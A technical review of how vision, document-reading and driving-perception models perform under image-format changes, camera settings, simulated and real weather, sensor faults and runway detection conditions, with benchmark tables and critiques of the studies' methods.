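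Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems in the images. It scored 94.8% when Sun and colleagues had it copy out the text from the image and then solve the copy as a separate question. Its answers averaged 618 characters for text but only 32 for images, which left no room for working. The researchers then trained it to respond to images with the worked solutions it had produced for the text versions, and its score rose to 92.7%. This training left the visual part of the network unchanged. The original gap therefore came mostly from how the model had learned to respond to images, and can't be explained by lost information or poor visual perception.

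Other comparisons also suggest that misread words are a minor cause of the difference between models' answers to text and to pictures of printed text. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues measured how consistently 15 models answered the same questions when given as text and as images. GPT-5-mini had a consistency score of 90.7 and the much weaker Phi-3.5 had 19.3, and leaving out every question with misread text changed neither score by more than 0.1. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), showing the text as an image lowered the score of the model Ovis2.5-9B by 1.0 point on perception questions and 9.4 points on reasoning questions.

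Models that do as well with images as with digital text can do worse again when the format changes slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on school mathematics when the image contained both the instructions and the problem, but 4.5% when the instructions came separately as text. GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5% to 85.1% after the same change. Changing only the font changed some scores by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered them the most.

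Training recovers less when the model has to recognise objects. Hua and colleagues trained one model on 116,722 examples with pictures in place of some words, and it still lost 16.7 points on pictures, compared with 26.8 after training on the same examples as plain text.

Questions about scientific articles provide the clearest evidence that models do not generally do worse with images than with text. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% correctly from images of the PDF pages and 51.9% from the text, and the four other models tested also did better with the images. Sun and colleagues think this is because models train on large numbers of real document pages. The page layout may also help, since plain text loses some of it. On Wikipedia content, however, GPT-5.2 did worse with images, answering 97.5% correctly from text and 71.7% from screenshots.

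### Photographing pictures again

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek and colleagues tested a real camera by displaying ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographing them. The room had two ceiling lamps, and the camera had adjustable settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images.

*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a test set that works out to 1,000 pictures photographed 64 times each, half the time with the lamps on and half with them off. Shutter times ranged from a quarter of a second to a thousandth, and apertures from f/5 to f/16. The brightest combination of shutter time and aperture therefore lets in about 2,500 times as much light as the darkest. By the square-root rule for photon noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 50 times lower at the darkest combination, as long as the bright pixels don't saturate.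 The camera also had three sensitivity settings, but these only amplify what the pixels have already collected.

For ImageNet-ES Diverse, the follow-up collection in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), the group photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. It used prints because they reflect light, as most things on a road do, whereas a screen emits its own.

This design isolates the effect of a camera setting well because the object and its correct label stay the same across photographs. A comparison with the original file isolates it less well because it also includes any damage done by the screen or printer. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work with prints. The published photographs looked more degraded than the new ones, and many of those taken with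 automatic exposure were dark. In the published set, choosing camera settings to suit the recognition model had worked better than automatic exposure, but this advantage disappeared in the new photographs. Some of the loss of accuracy in such tests may therefore come from the printing, cropping or choice of camera.

Accuracy can also drop when a dark picture still contains enough detail to identify the object, because a model trained on well-exposed pictures may fail on dark ones. To find out whether the camera has lost necessary information, researchers would need to retrain the model on dark photographs and measure how much of the drop in accuracy remained.

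### Scanned and photographed documents

*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) contains 1,355 pages from papers, books, financial reports and other documents, each captured again as a scan and four phone photographs. The photographs show the page warped, on a screen, in uneven light and at an angle. Every copy has the same correct answers as the clean file. *RankShift* (2026) therefore attributes differences in how systems rank on the clean and scanned pages to the capture alone, although capture can both remove detail and make a page look unfamiliar.

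The best systems now lose little accuracy when documents are scanned or photographed. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives Xiaomi-OCR-0 an overall score of 95.24 out of 100 across the five conditions. The maximum score on the clean files is 100, so scanning and photographing lowered this system's score by at most 4.8 points on average. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 2.05 points lower overall, so its average loss was at most 6.8 points.

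Xiaomi's lead was largest on warped pages, at 2.98 points. It was 2.11 points in uneven light and averaged about 1.7 across scans, screen photographs and angled pages. In a harsher test with glare, blur and distorted perspective, Xiaomi-OCR-0 scored 87.94 and the leading system scored 88.53, so their losses could be as large as 12 points.

Less capable software does much worse, even on plain scans. In *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026), one conversion tool scores 70.27 on them, though some of its errors may be unrelated to scanning. Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products. The makers of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 built the five-condition benchmark on which they report the best results.

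### Pages and streets

A photographed page is a much easier subject than a street seen from a moving car. The page is flat, still and fills most of the picture, and the user can take another photograph if the first is blurred. A person beside a broken-down car at dusk may fill only a small part of the frame, and the approaching car may have only two seconds to respond.

Text is also easier to recover from noise than images of people, shadows and debris on a road, because letters come from a fixed alphabet. Software can restore a blurred letter to an exact symbol, much as a digital circuit restores a bit, and neighbouring words help when a letter is unreadable.

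Researchers can compare a scanned document with its original file, but they have no error-free recording of a real road to compare with the camera's. They have to rely on human labels or better sensors for the correct answer, or start with a good recording and add noise to it.

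## Benchmarks with simulated noise, weather and sensor faults

Researchers build a corruption benchmark by using software to damage recordings that people have already labelled. They add noise, blur, fog or a sensor failure at several strengths, run the same model on the clean and damaged versions, and compare the scores. The labels stay correct because the objects have not moved. Other groups can repeat the damage exactly, which is impossible with real rain. But simulated rain may differ from real rain in ways that affect a detector's accuracy.

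### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, on which many later tests are based. It contains ImageNet's test photographs with 15 corruptions, including random noise, motion blur and fog, each at five severities. Some corruptions are harder to cope with than others, so the score for each one is relative to that of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

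CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ is the model's error rate at the mildest severity, and A₁ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. A model that does as badly as AlexNet on every corruption scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

The table gives an invented example with only two corruptions.

| | Clean pictures | Fog, average of five severities | Noise, average of five severities |
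|---|---|---|---|
| New model's error rate | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| AlexNet's error rate | 30% | 60% | 75% |

The new model's CE is 30/60, or 50%, for fog and 60/75, or 80%, for noise, so its mCE is 65%. It seems much more robust than AlexNet, but it was also better on clean pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, therefore defines a relative score that first subtracts each model's clean error rate. Fog adds 20 points to the new model's error rate and 30 to AlexNet's, so the relative score is 20/30, or 67%. Noise adds 50 points and 45 points, so the score is 50/45, or 111%. The new model still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in noise, but its accuracy drops by more percentage points.

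Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in this relative robustness between AlexNet and ResNet, a later and much more accurate type of network. ResNet made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures mainly because it made fewer mistakes on all pictures.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

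### Familiar and unfamiliar noise

The 2018 version of the paper has a rule against training models on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, because the benchmark tests how they handle new kinds of damage. An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in the same year shows why the rule matters. People and neural networks named the objects in distorted pictures, and people did better with nearly every distortion. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on it but did very poorly on others. For example, training on scattered black and white dots did not help with another kind of random noise.

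When Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in 2021, the best ones beat people on most of the sets of distorted images, although they still made different mistakes from people. Some of these models had trained on up to a thousand times as many pictures as earlier networks. Such large collections probably include many blurred, dark and foggy photographs, so a newer model's good score may partly reflect training on similar images, and it does not guarantee that the model can handle a fault missing from its training data.

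In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to object detection, including in street scenes. The scores of standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their scores on clean images.

### Faults in camera, radar and lidar recordings

More recent driving benchmarks also damage radar and lidar data. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, build Occluded nuScenes from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings from six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. They add dirt, water, scratches or haze to the camera images. For radar, they switch off one of the five units, delete up to 99% of the points, or shift every point by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres. For lidar, they delete points on one side of the car, within a chosen angle, or at random.

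Three models that combine sensor data into a map seen from above all scored lower on damaged data. SimpleBEV's score for marking the areas that vehicles occupy fell from 47.4 to 34.3, a loss of 28%. BEVCar's score for mapping the road fell from 70.9 to 60.1, and BEVFusion's average precision for detecting objects fell from 56.6 to 48.6. Each model has only one score for damaged data, so the results do not separate the effect of a dirty lens from that of a dead radar, or light damage from heavy damage.

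An average over several faults also depends on what the designers count as light or heavy. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the camera faults changed the pictures, using an index that equals 1 when two pictures are identical. The lightest dirt lowered the index by 0.43, almost as much as the heaviest water blur (0.45), while the heaviest dirt lowered it by 0.88. A model may therefore handle "heavy" water better than "heavy" dirt only because the water changed the pictures less.

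Some simulated faults also differ from real ones. Deleting lidar points at random, as Kumar and colleagues do to imitate fog or heavy rain, removes the same share of points at every distance. Real fog weakens distant echoes far more than near ones, so the lidar loses distant objects first. A model could cope with losing half its points at random and still miss a broken-down car in fog. Random deletion also leaves out the phantom points that fog creates.

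Researchers even disagree about which sensors a simulation should degrade. Kumar and colleagues shifted radar points to imitate heavy rain and fog, whereas Panwar and colleagues left radar unaltered in their simulated fog.

In Occluded nuScenes, the software picks the failed radar at random for each frame, so a direction the radars miss in one frame is usually visible in the next. A radar that breaks on the road leaves the same blind area in every frame, so tracking software cannot fill the gap from recent measurements. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated faults only approximate real ones, and describe the most extreme settings as stress tests.

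### Models that plan the car's path

A lower detection score does not show whether a car would drive worse. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested planning directly on 250 nuScenes scenes (5,689 frames). They had models predict the car's path over the next three seconds from each frame. Some of the models were vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write out the path as text. Liao and colleagues damaged the camera and lidar data in six ways at three severities and measured how often the predicted paths led to a collision. The table shows the collision rates for five of the six types of damage.

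| Model | Clean | Darkness | Fog | Rain | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language model) | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.59% | 0.69% | 1.18% |
| VAD-Base (no language model) | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.53% | 0.89% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.44% | 0.46% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

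Motion blur raised UniAD's collision rate to nine times its rate on clean data. The largest increase in any weather condition was about fivefold, in snow, although Liao and colleagues attribute the ninefold increase to extreme weather. Motion blur raised UniAD's average path error much less, from 0.66 to 1.18 metres, so small changes in a path can cause many more collisions.

Liao and colleagues conclude that models with a language component are more robust to damaged sensor data. The ratio between damaged and clean scores supports this, but it can be misleading. OpenEMMA has the best ratio because it was already the worst model on clean data. UniAD has the worst ratio, but it collided less often than OpenEMMA in darkness and about as often in fog and rain. The comparison also involves few collisions, with UniAD colliding in only about seven of the 5,689 predictions on clean data. Liao and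 colleagues also built their own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, and the originals might perform differently.

Liao and colleagues' own model, RoboDriveVLM, also uses lidar and radar, and it had the lowest collision rate of the five models in every damaged condition. Darkness affected it most, raising its average path error from 0.39 to 0.57 metres. Liao and colleagues had left the lidar data intact in that test because lidar does not need daylight, so the model evidently relied on its cameras even when it had good lidar data, and the lidar did not fully make up for their loss.

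Another version of RoboDriveVLM, which was adjusted using 32 test samples before the scored run, had a collision rate of 0.19% in darkness and 0.13% or 0.14% in the other conditions. The adjustment gave that version some exposure to the damaged inputs, which the ImageNet-C rule is meant to prevent.

All these collisions are overlaps between a predicted path and the recorded positions of other road users. The car never follows the predicted path, so a bad decision in one frame cannot put it in a worse position in the next. Measuring that effect requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's decisions move the vehicle and change what it senses next.

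### Approaching a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the American standards institute NIST tracked detections over a car's whole approach to a stop sign instead of scoring separate frames. They used the driving simulator CARLA to move the car at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h). The detectors did not control the car, but the simulation showed whether they recognised the sign in time.

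The stopping distance in metres is s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, a car needs about 26 metres to stop. Vassilev and colleagues set the limit at 25.55 metres.

Five detectors each gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the stop sign, and any score below 0.20 counted as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within the stopping distance, and not drop below that level afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues used the standard deviation of the five scores to measure how much the detectors disagreed. If three detectors score 0.9 and two score zero, the average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.44.

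The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, making 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more obstacles. Fog and a low sun had the most effect of the weather settings. The table shows the clear baseline and five of the difficult scenarios that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail.

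| Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign fully visible | Above 0.75 | Before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.6 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
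| Dusk with very heavy rain and fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |

In the four ambulance scenarios, the obstruction caused most of the delay in recognition. The ambulance alone delayed recognition to 13.6 metres on a clear day, and bad weather delayed it by only another metre or two.

In the scenario with the tree, the average score almost reached the required 0.75 at the stopping distance and passed it at about 20 metres, but then fell well below it and did not stay above it until about 8 metres. A test on single frames would miss this drop, which might have made a car that began braking at 20 metres stop braking.

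The test was lenient in rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario. By their own formula, a car on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25 needs about 51 metres to stop, so a detector could pass the test and still recognise the sign too late. Averaging the scores of five detectors, however, made the test stricter. If one detector misses the sign entirely, the other four need an average score of 0.94 to pass, whereas a car using only the best detector might recognise the sign sooner.

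Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average score rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres. At 25 mph, the score was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and only passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. These two drives show that late recognition and sudden drops also happen outside the simulator, but they are too few to check the accuracy of the simulated results. CARLA simplifies the weather and leaves out the motion blur that a real camera produces at speed, which was the corruption that raised UniAD's collision rate most.

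Disagreement among detectors is a useful sign of trouble, but the 25 mph drive shows that they can also agree when all of them are wrong. At the stopping distance, all five detectors missed the sign, so their standard deviation was close to zero. All five had been trained on the same photographs, MS COCO, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Low disagreement is therefore reassuring only if the detectors are unlikely to fail together.

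### Perception errors and collisions

Researchers can bypass the sensors and put mistakes directly into the list of objects that the driving software receives, to find out which errors cause crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in a closed-loop simulation in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An automated car had to cross a junction with no traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicted when a gap would open and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

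They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them. Both groups included a model of ordinary sensor error. The car collided in between 1% and 2% of the runs without added errors, and the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the runs with added errors. Odds and probability are almost the same for events this rare, so the added errors made a collision about three times as likely.

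| Added error | Odds of a collision compared with no added error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One real car missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| All cars in a blind area missing | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

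Missed detections were the most dangerous, but phantom cars also more than doubled the odds. Besides causing unnecessary braking, a phantom car can make the software aim for a different gap, which may be less safe.

Several errors caused no detectable increase in collisions. A delay of 0.29 seconds, in which a crossing car at full speed travels about 4 metres, made no significant difference, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating all positions to the left had no significant effect at any angle. Rotating them to the right had no significant effect at 5 degrees but raised the odds fourfold at 10 degrees and sevenfold at 25. Nascimento and colleagues think this difference depends on the layout of the junction and the direction of the traffic. The errors in distance had no significant effect overall, but the confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds.

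Errors that lasted through a whole run raised the odds of a collision more than intermittent ones. At a setting of 25%, for example, intermittent errors appeared in about a quarter of all processing cycles, which lasted about 15 milliseconds each, while lasting errors appeared in about a quarter of runs and stayed until the end. The total amount of error was roughly equal, but across all settings the odds of a collision were 3.86 times the baseline with lasting errors and 2.34 times with intermittent ones. This supports the theoretical point that linked misses are more dangerous than the same number scattered at random.

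Nascimento and colleagues also report that the added errors brought the car closer to other traffic, but this result is doubtful. The closest distance averaged 8.62 metres in runs without added errors and was 1.73 metres shorter in runs set up for lasting errors. The chance of an error in each of those runs was set at one of five levels, from 1% to 50%, which average about 18%, so roughly 82% of the runs contained no added error. Even if the closest distance had fallen to zero in every run with an error, the average would have dropped by only about 1.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the two groups. The collision results are more credible, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at the 1% and 5% settings, when few errors occurred. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

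These effect sizes apply to one junction and a deliberately simple controller. A car with better tracking might ignore a brief miss, and one on a motorway would face different dangers. But the simulation shows that the consequences of a mistake can depend heavily on which object it affects. The odds of a collision were six times the baseline when the missing or phantom car was first in line, but only a quarter of the baseline when it was third, perhaps because of how the cars were spaced. A detection benchmark would count a miss of either car as the same error.

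## Physical tests on tracks, roads and runways

In physical tests, real sensors record real objects. In closed-loop tests, the software also steers the vehicle. Each run takes time and money, so most results come from a few runs with one vehicle.

### The same disturbances on recordings and on the road

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, directly compared tests on recordings with tests on the road. They wrote software that adds 72 kinds of disturbance to sensor data, 41 for camera pictures and 31 for lidar points, and used it on two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat. The camera system is a small neural network that turns each picture directly into a steering command. The lidar system groups neighbouring points into boxes, plans a path around them and follows it.

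In the first stage, Lambertenghi and colleagues damaged a 128-second recording of a street and measured how much this changed each system's output.

The second stage, hardware in the loop, replayed recordings on the car's own computers to find out which disturbances the software could add quickly enough for live driving. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera picture and 200 for a lidar scan. Five of the camera disturbances were too slow on average. Two detailed snow simulations for lidar took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote simpler versions of the weather effects, in which the chance that a point stays in the scan falls exponentially with distance.

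In the third stage, called vehicle in the loop, the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings, while the software corrupted the live sensor data. The researchers applied each disturbance at its strongest setting first and tried weaker settings only after a failure.

The table compares the first and third stages for eight of the camera disturbances. The middle column shows the typical steering wheel error, calculated from the published mean squared error, at the disturbance strength that produced the largest error.

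| Disturbance | Typical steering error on the recording | Drive at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Steering too erratic to set off |
| False colours | 101° | Collision |
| Sun glare | 86° | Turned too little in a bend |
| Raindrops | 79° | Completed |
| JPEG compression | 49° | Turned too sharply |
| Pixelation | 36° | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| Gaussian noise | 29° | Completed |
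| High-pass filter | 18° | Collision after 96% of the route |

The image changes that caused the largest steering errors on the recording also caused failures on the road, but smaller errors on the recording were a poor predictor of failure. Simulated raindrops produced more than four times the steering error of the high-pass filter, which removes broad areas of light and shade, yet the car finished the route with the raindrops and failed to finish it with the filter.

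On the road, the researchers tried three kinds of random pixel noise (Gaussian, impulse and speckle), and the car finished at the strongest setting of each. This fits the theory that independent errors in many pixels largely cancel out. The researchers could not test simulated photon noise on the road because it took too long to compute.

For lidar, the first stage measured the share of the system's original detections that remained after the data was damaged. Thinning the points at random left 74% of detections on average, and removing whole beams left 75%. On the road, the car finished the route under the strongest random thinning, but with missing beams it collided at two of the three strengths. Impulse noise left 96% of detections, but the car still failed at every strength.

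Lambertenghi and colleagues think the cause is flicker. During real drives, parked cars disappeared from the detections for a few frames and then reappeared. Such gaps barely lower the share of detections that survive, but the planning software may steer towards a parked car while it is undetected, or keep changing its path as the detection comes and goes.

To test how well the recordings predicted failures overall, the researchers ranked the combinations of disturbance and strength by error on the recordings and again by failure on the road. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores on recordings therefore helped predict failures, but not well enough to show which disturbances were safe.

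They also report that none of the five camera combinations that did worst on the recording was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the third stage had only 119 drives, about one for each combination, so most failure rates can only be 0 or 100%. Many combinations therefore tie for the highest failure rate, and which of them count as the worst five is largely arbitrary.

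Both systems are research software. The camera network follows a 2016 design and was trained on the same street, and the lidar system finds objects using geometry rather than a neural network. A commercial system with several sensors and better tracking might ignore a parked car's brief disappearance. The mismatch between recordings and driving probably applies to more systems than the list of harmful disturbances does, because it arises from feedback between steering and sensing, which every self-driving car has.

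### Real rain, mud and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues also test-drove the camera system with real disturbances instead of simulated ones. The original network completed all three runs in normal conditions but only one of three on a wet road. It completed none with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops or with the sun in the camera's view. In sunlight, two of its three runs ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route.

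The same network failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had finished its drive with the strongest simulated ones. The real-weather runs used a longer version of the route, which may explain some of the difference, but the network failed between 35% and 61% of the way along it, so the extra distance at the end was not the reason. Simulated glare predicted the real result better, since it stopped the car at the three strongest settings.

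A second version of the network, also trained on pictures with simulated disturbances, completed all 15 runs. This is encouraging, but a network that failed in 18% of such runs would still complete 15 in a row about once in 20 attempts. By the same standard, three successes in one kind of weather are compatible with a failure rate of over 60%. The retrained network was also trained on about twice as many pictures as the original, all from the same street, and it drove slightly more accurately even in normal conditions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra training in general rather than from the disturbances.

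### Perception Characteristics Distance

Engineers working on automated driving want to know how far ahead the software can reliably detect objects, which average precision does not measure. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this distance in metres. For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its predicted box and the true box. For example, a confidence of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.6 give a score of 0.48.

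They then fit a curve for the average score at each distance and estimate how widely the scores scatter around it. The scatter changes with distance, so they split the road into stretches within which it is roughly constant. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

PCD = the largest distance x at which P(score at x > y) > p

The user chooses y, the lowest acceptable score, and p, the minimum probability that the detector's score exceeds y.

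Suppose the scores average 0.55 at 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.45 at 80 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the threshold y is 0.5, the detector has a 69% chance of a good enough score at 60 metres and a 40% chance at 80. If the required chance is 50%, the PCD lies between the two distances. If it is 90%, the detector already falls short at 60 metres, so the PCD is probably shorter, even though the detector and the pictures are the same.

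The definition takes the farthest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at some nearer distance. The stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues show that this can happen. Their rule requires the score to stay above the threshold for the rest of the approach, which makes it safer for braking.

Jiang and colleagues collected 1,231 pictures on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that spray artificial rain. A car with a camera drove towards a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy from up to 250 metres away. The pictures cover a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night with streetlights. The paper's main text gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour, but its supplement gives two rates, 20 and 40.

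They tested five publicly available detectors without retraining them. The table shows the average PCD in metres over the whole range of both thresholds.

| Detector | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Dummy, clear day | Dummy, rainy day | Dummy, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
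| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

Rain shortened the detection distance for the car by 7% to 45% in daylight and by 38% to 96% at night. Deformable DETR was the best at detecting the car on a clear day but the worst on a rainy night, while GLIP went from worst to best.

GLIP detected the dummy at an average of 24.2 metres on a rainy night. A car at 48 km/h needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, more than twice that distance, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. But the 24.2 metres is an average over lenient and strict detection rules, and some of the strict ones are almost impossible to satisfy. An emergency brake could use a lenient rule and react from farther away, but it would raise more false alarms. The score also penalises loose bounding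 boxes, although a car can brake for a person whose box is a little too wide.

PCD and average precision sometimes favour different detectors. For the car on a rainy night, DyHead had the higher average precision (36.2% against GLIP's 28.8%, with a minimum overlap of 50%), but its average PCD was 16 metres shorter. GLIP's scores were higher and steadier over the distances that mattered. PCD broadly agreed with the older measures in 11 of the 16 experiments, some of which tested software that traces an object's outline.

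Streetlights helped four of the five detectors find the car but made all five worse at finding the dummy. GLIP's detection distance for the dummy fell from 24.2 metres to 13.6. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain. Jiang and colleagues noticed in pilot tests that the poncho produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see, so they kept it on in dry weather too to avoid distorting the comparison with rain. The halo may have stood out less under streetlights than against a dark road, which is one possible reason the detectors did worse.

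The tests did not include a clear night, so the data cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of rain in the dark. The results also depend on one car and one dummy, both standing a lane to the side of the test car's path. GLIP scored better on the dummy in daytime rain than on a clear day, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

### Euro NCAP's robustness requirements

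Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, changed its crash-avoidance tests for 2026 because a car that does well on a test track in daylight may do much worse on a dark road. Besides the standard scenarios, the new protocol has "robustness layers", which vary the conditions. Some mainly challenge the sensors, with darkness down to 1 lux, glare, rain, fog, dirt or roadside clutter. Others mainly challenge the control software, for example by changing the other car's speed, position or heading.

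In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how these variations affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with one forward camera and one long-range radar, both current automotive products running their makers' detection software. Satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres gave the true position of the target car. They counted a detection as correct if it was within 5 metres of the target or 15% of the target's distance, whichever was greater. At 100 metres, a reported position could be 15 metres out and still count, so the detection rates are generous.

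| Variation | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Far fewer detections, larger errors in distance and speed | No significant effect |
| Target car at a different heading | Fewer detections at 100–150 m, larger distance errors up to 100 m | Larger sideways error with a stationary car |
| Roadside clutter | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error |
| Different target speed | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error in some scenarios |

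Perez and colleagues plot the losses in graphs and grade each one as absent, observable or clear. They call the camera's loss at night very significant. The effect of heading is more surprising. Euro NCAP varies the heading to test the control software, but a car at an unfamiliar angle evidently also makes the camera's measurements worse.

In most of the tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected the car early enough to provide useful data. This was due more to the equipment than to the conditions. The camera's field of view was 52 degrees wide, and detecting crossing traffic would normally require additional radars at the corners of the vehicle.

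Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting their control software, without paying for better sensors in every car. The evidence for this is incomplete because they did not test rain, fog, dirt or glare, which they expect from earlier research to have a significant effect. For these conditions, Euro NCAP relies largely on data that manufacturers collect on public roads. The team also had an interest in the subject, as most of its members work for the testing company Applus+ IDIADA and one works for Euro NCAP.

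The study measured only the sensors' output, so it does not show whether a complete car would have braked in time. A car with both sensors could use the radar to make up for some of the camera's losses at night, but the radar cannot do everything the camera does. The target in these tests was a car, which returns a strong radar echo. In their mannequin tests, Rossman and colleagues found that a pedestrian's echo varies between sessions even under controlled conditions.

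### Finding a runway from the air

Landing an aircraft by camera is in some ways easier than driving a car by camera, because runways have standard markings and known positions, and nothing should be standing on them. But runways are hard to detect from far away. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) requires software to find the runway from up to 6 kilometres away. In its images, which are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, a runway 45 metres wide would be about seven pixels across at that distance. Shifting a box of that width sideways by one pixel cuts its overlap with the true box to 75%.

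Later stages depend on the box. In the design that Bougacha and colleagues adopt, the software crops the picture to the box, finds the runway's corners and uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The design comes from the company Daedalean, and America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the company's work on it in 2021.

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 pictures of runways from three satellite-image services and two flight simulators, all in good weather. At airports not in the training data, a standard detector reached an average precision of 96.7% when its predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least 50%, and 81.2% when the minimum was 75%. The detector usually found the runway but often placed the box imprecisely.

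The pictures are simulated, so the scores are a baseline and not a measure of performance in flight. Even switching from one kind of simulation to another caused errors. A detector trained only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from every other source. Bougacha and colleagues left clouds, bad weather and night for later work, partly because some of their sources cannot simulate them.

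In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO used real pictures taken from an aircraft during landing approaches at American airports. They trained a detector on 1,000 of the daytime pictures and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night pictures from eight other airports. They averaged its precision over minimum overlaps of 50% to 95% between the detected and actual runway areas.

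| Training pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| X-Plane only, day and night | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Real daytime and X-Plane day and night, simple mixture | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| The same mixture, with extra training to treat real and simulated runways alike | 67.5% | 43.8% |

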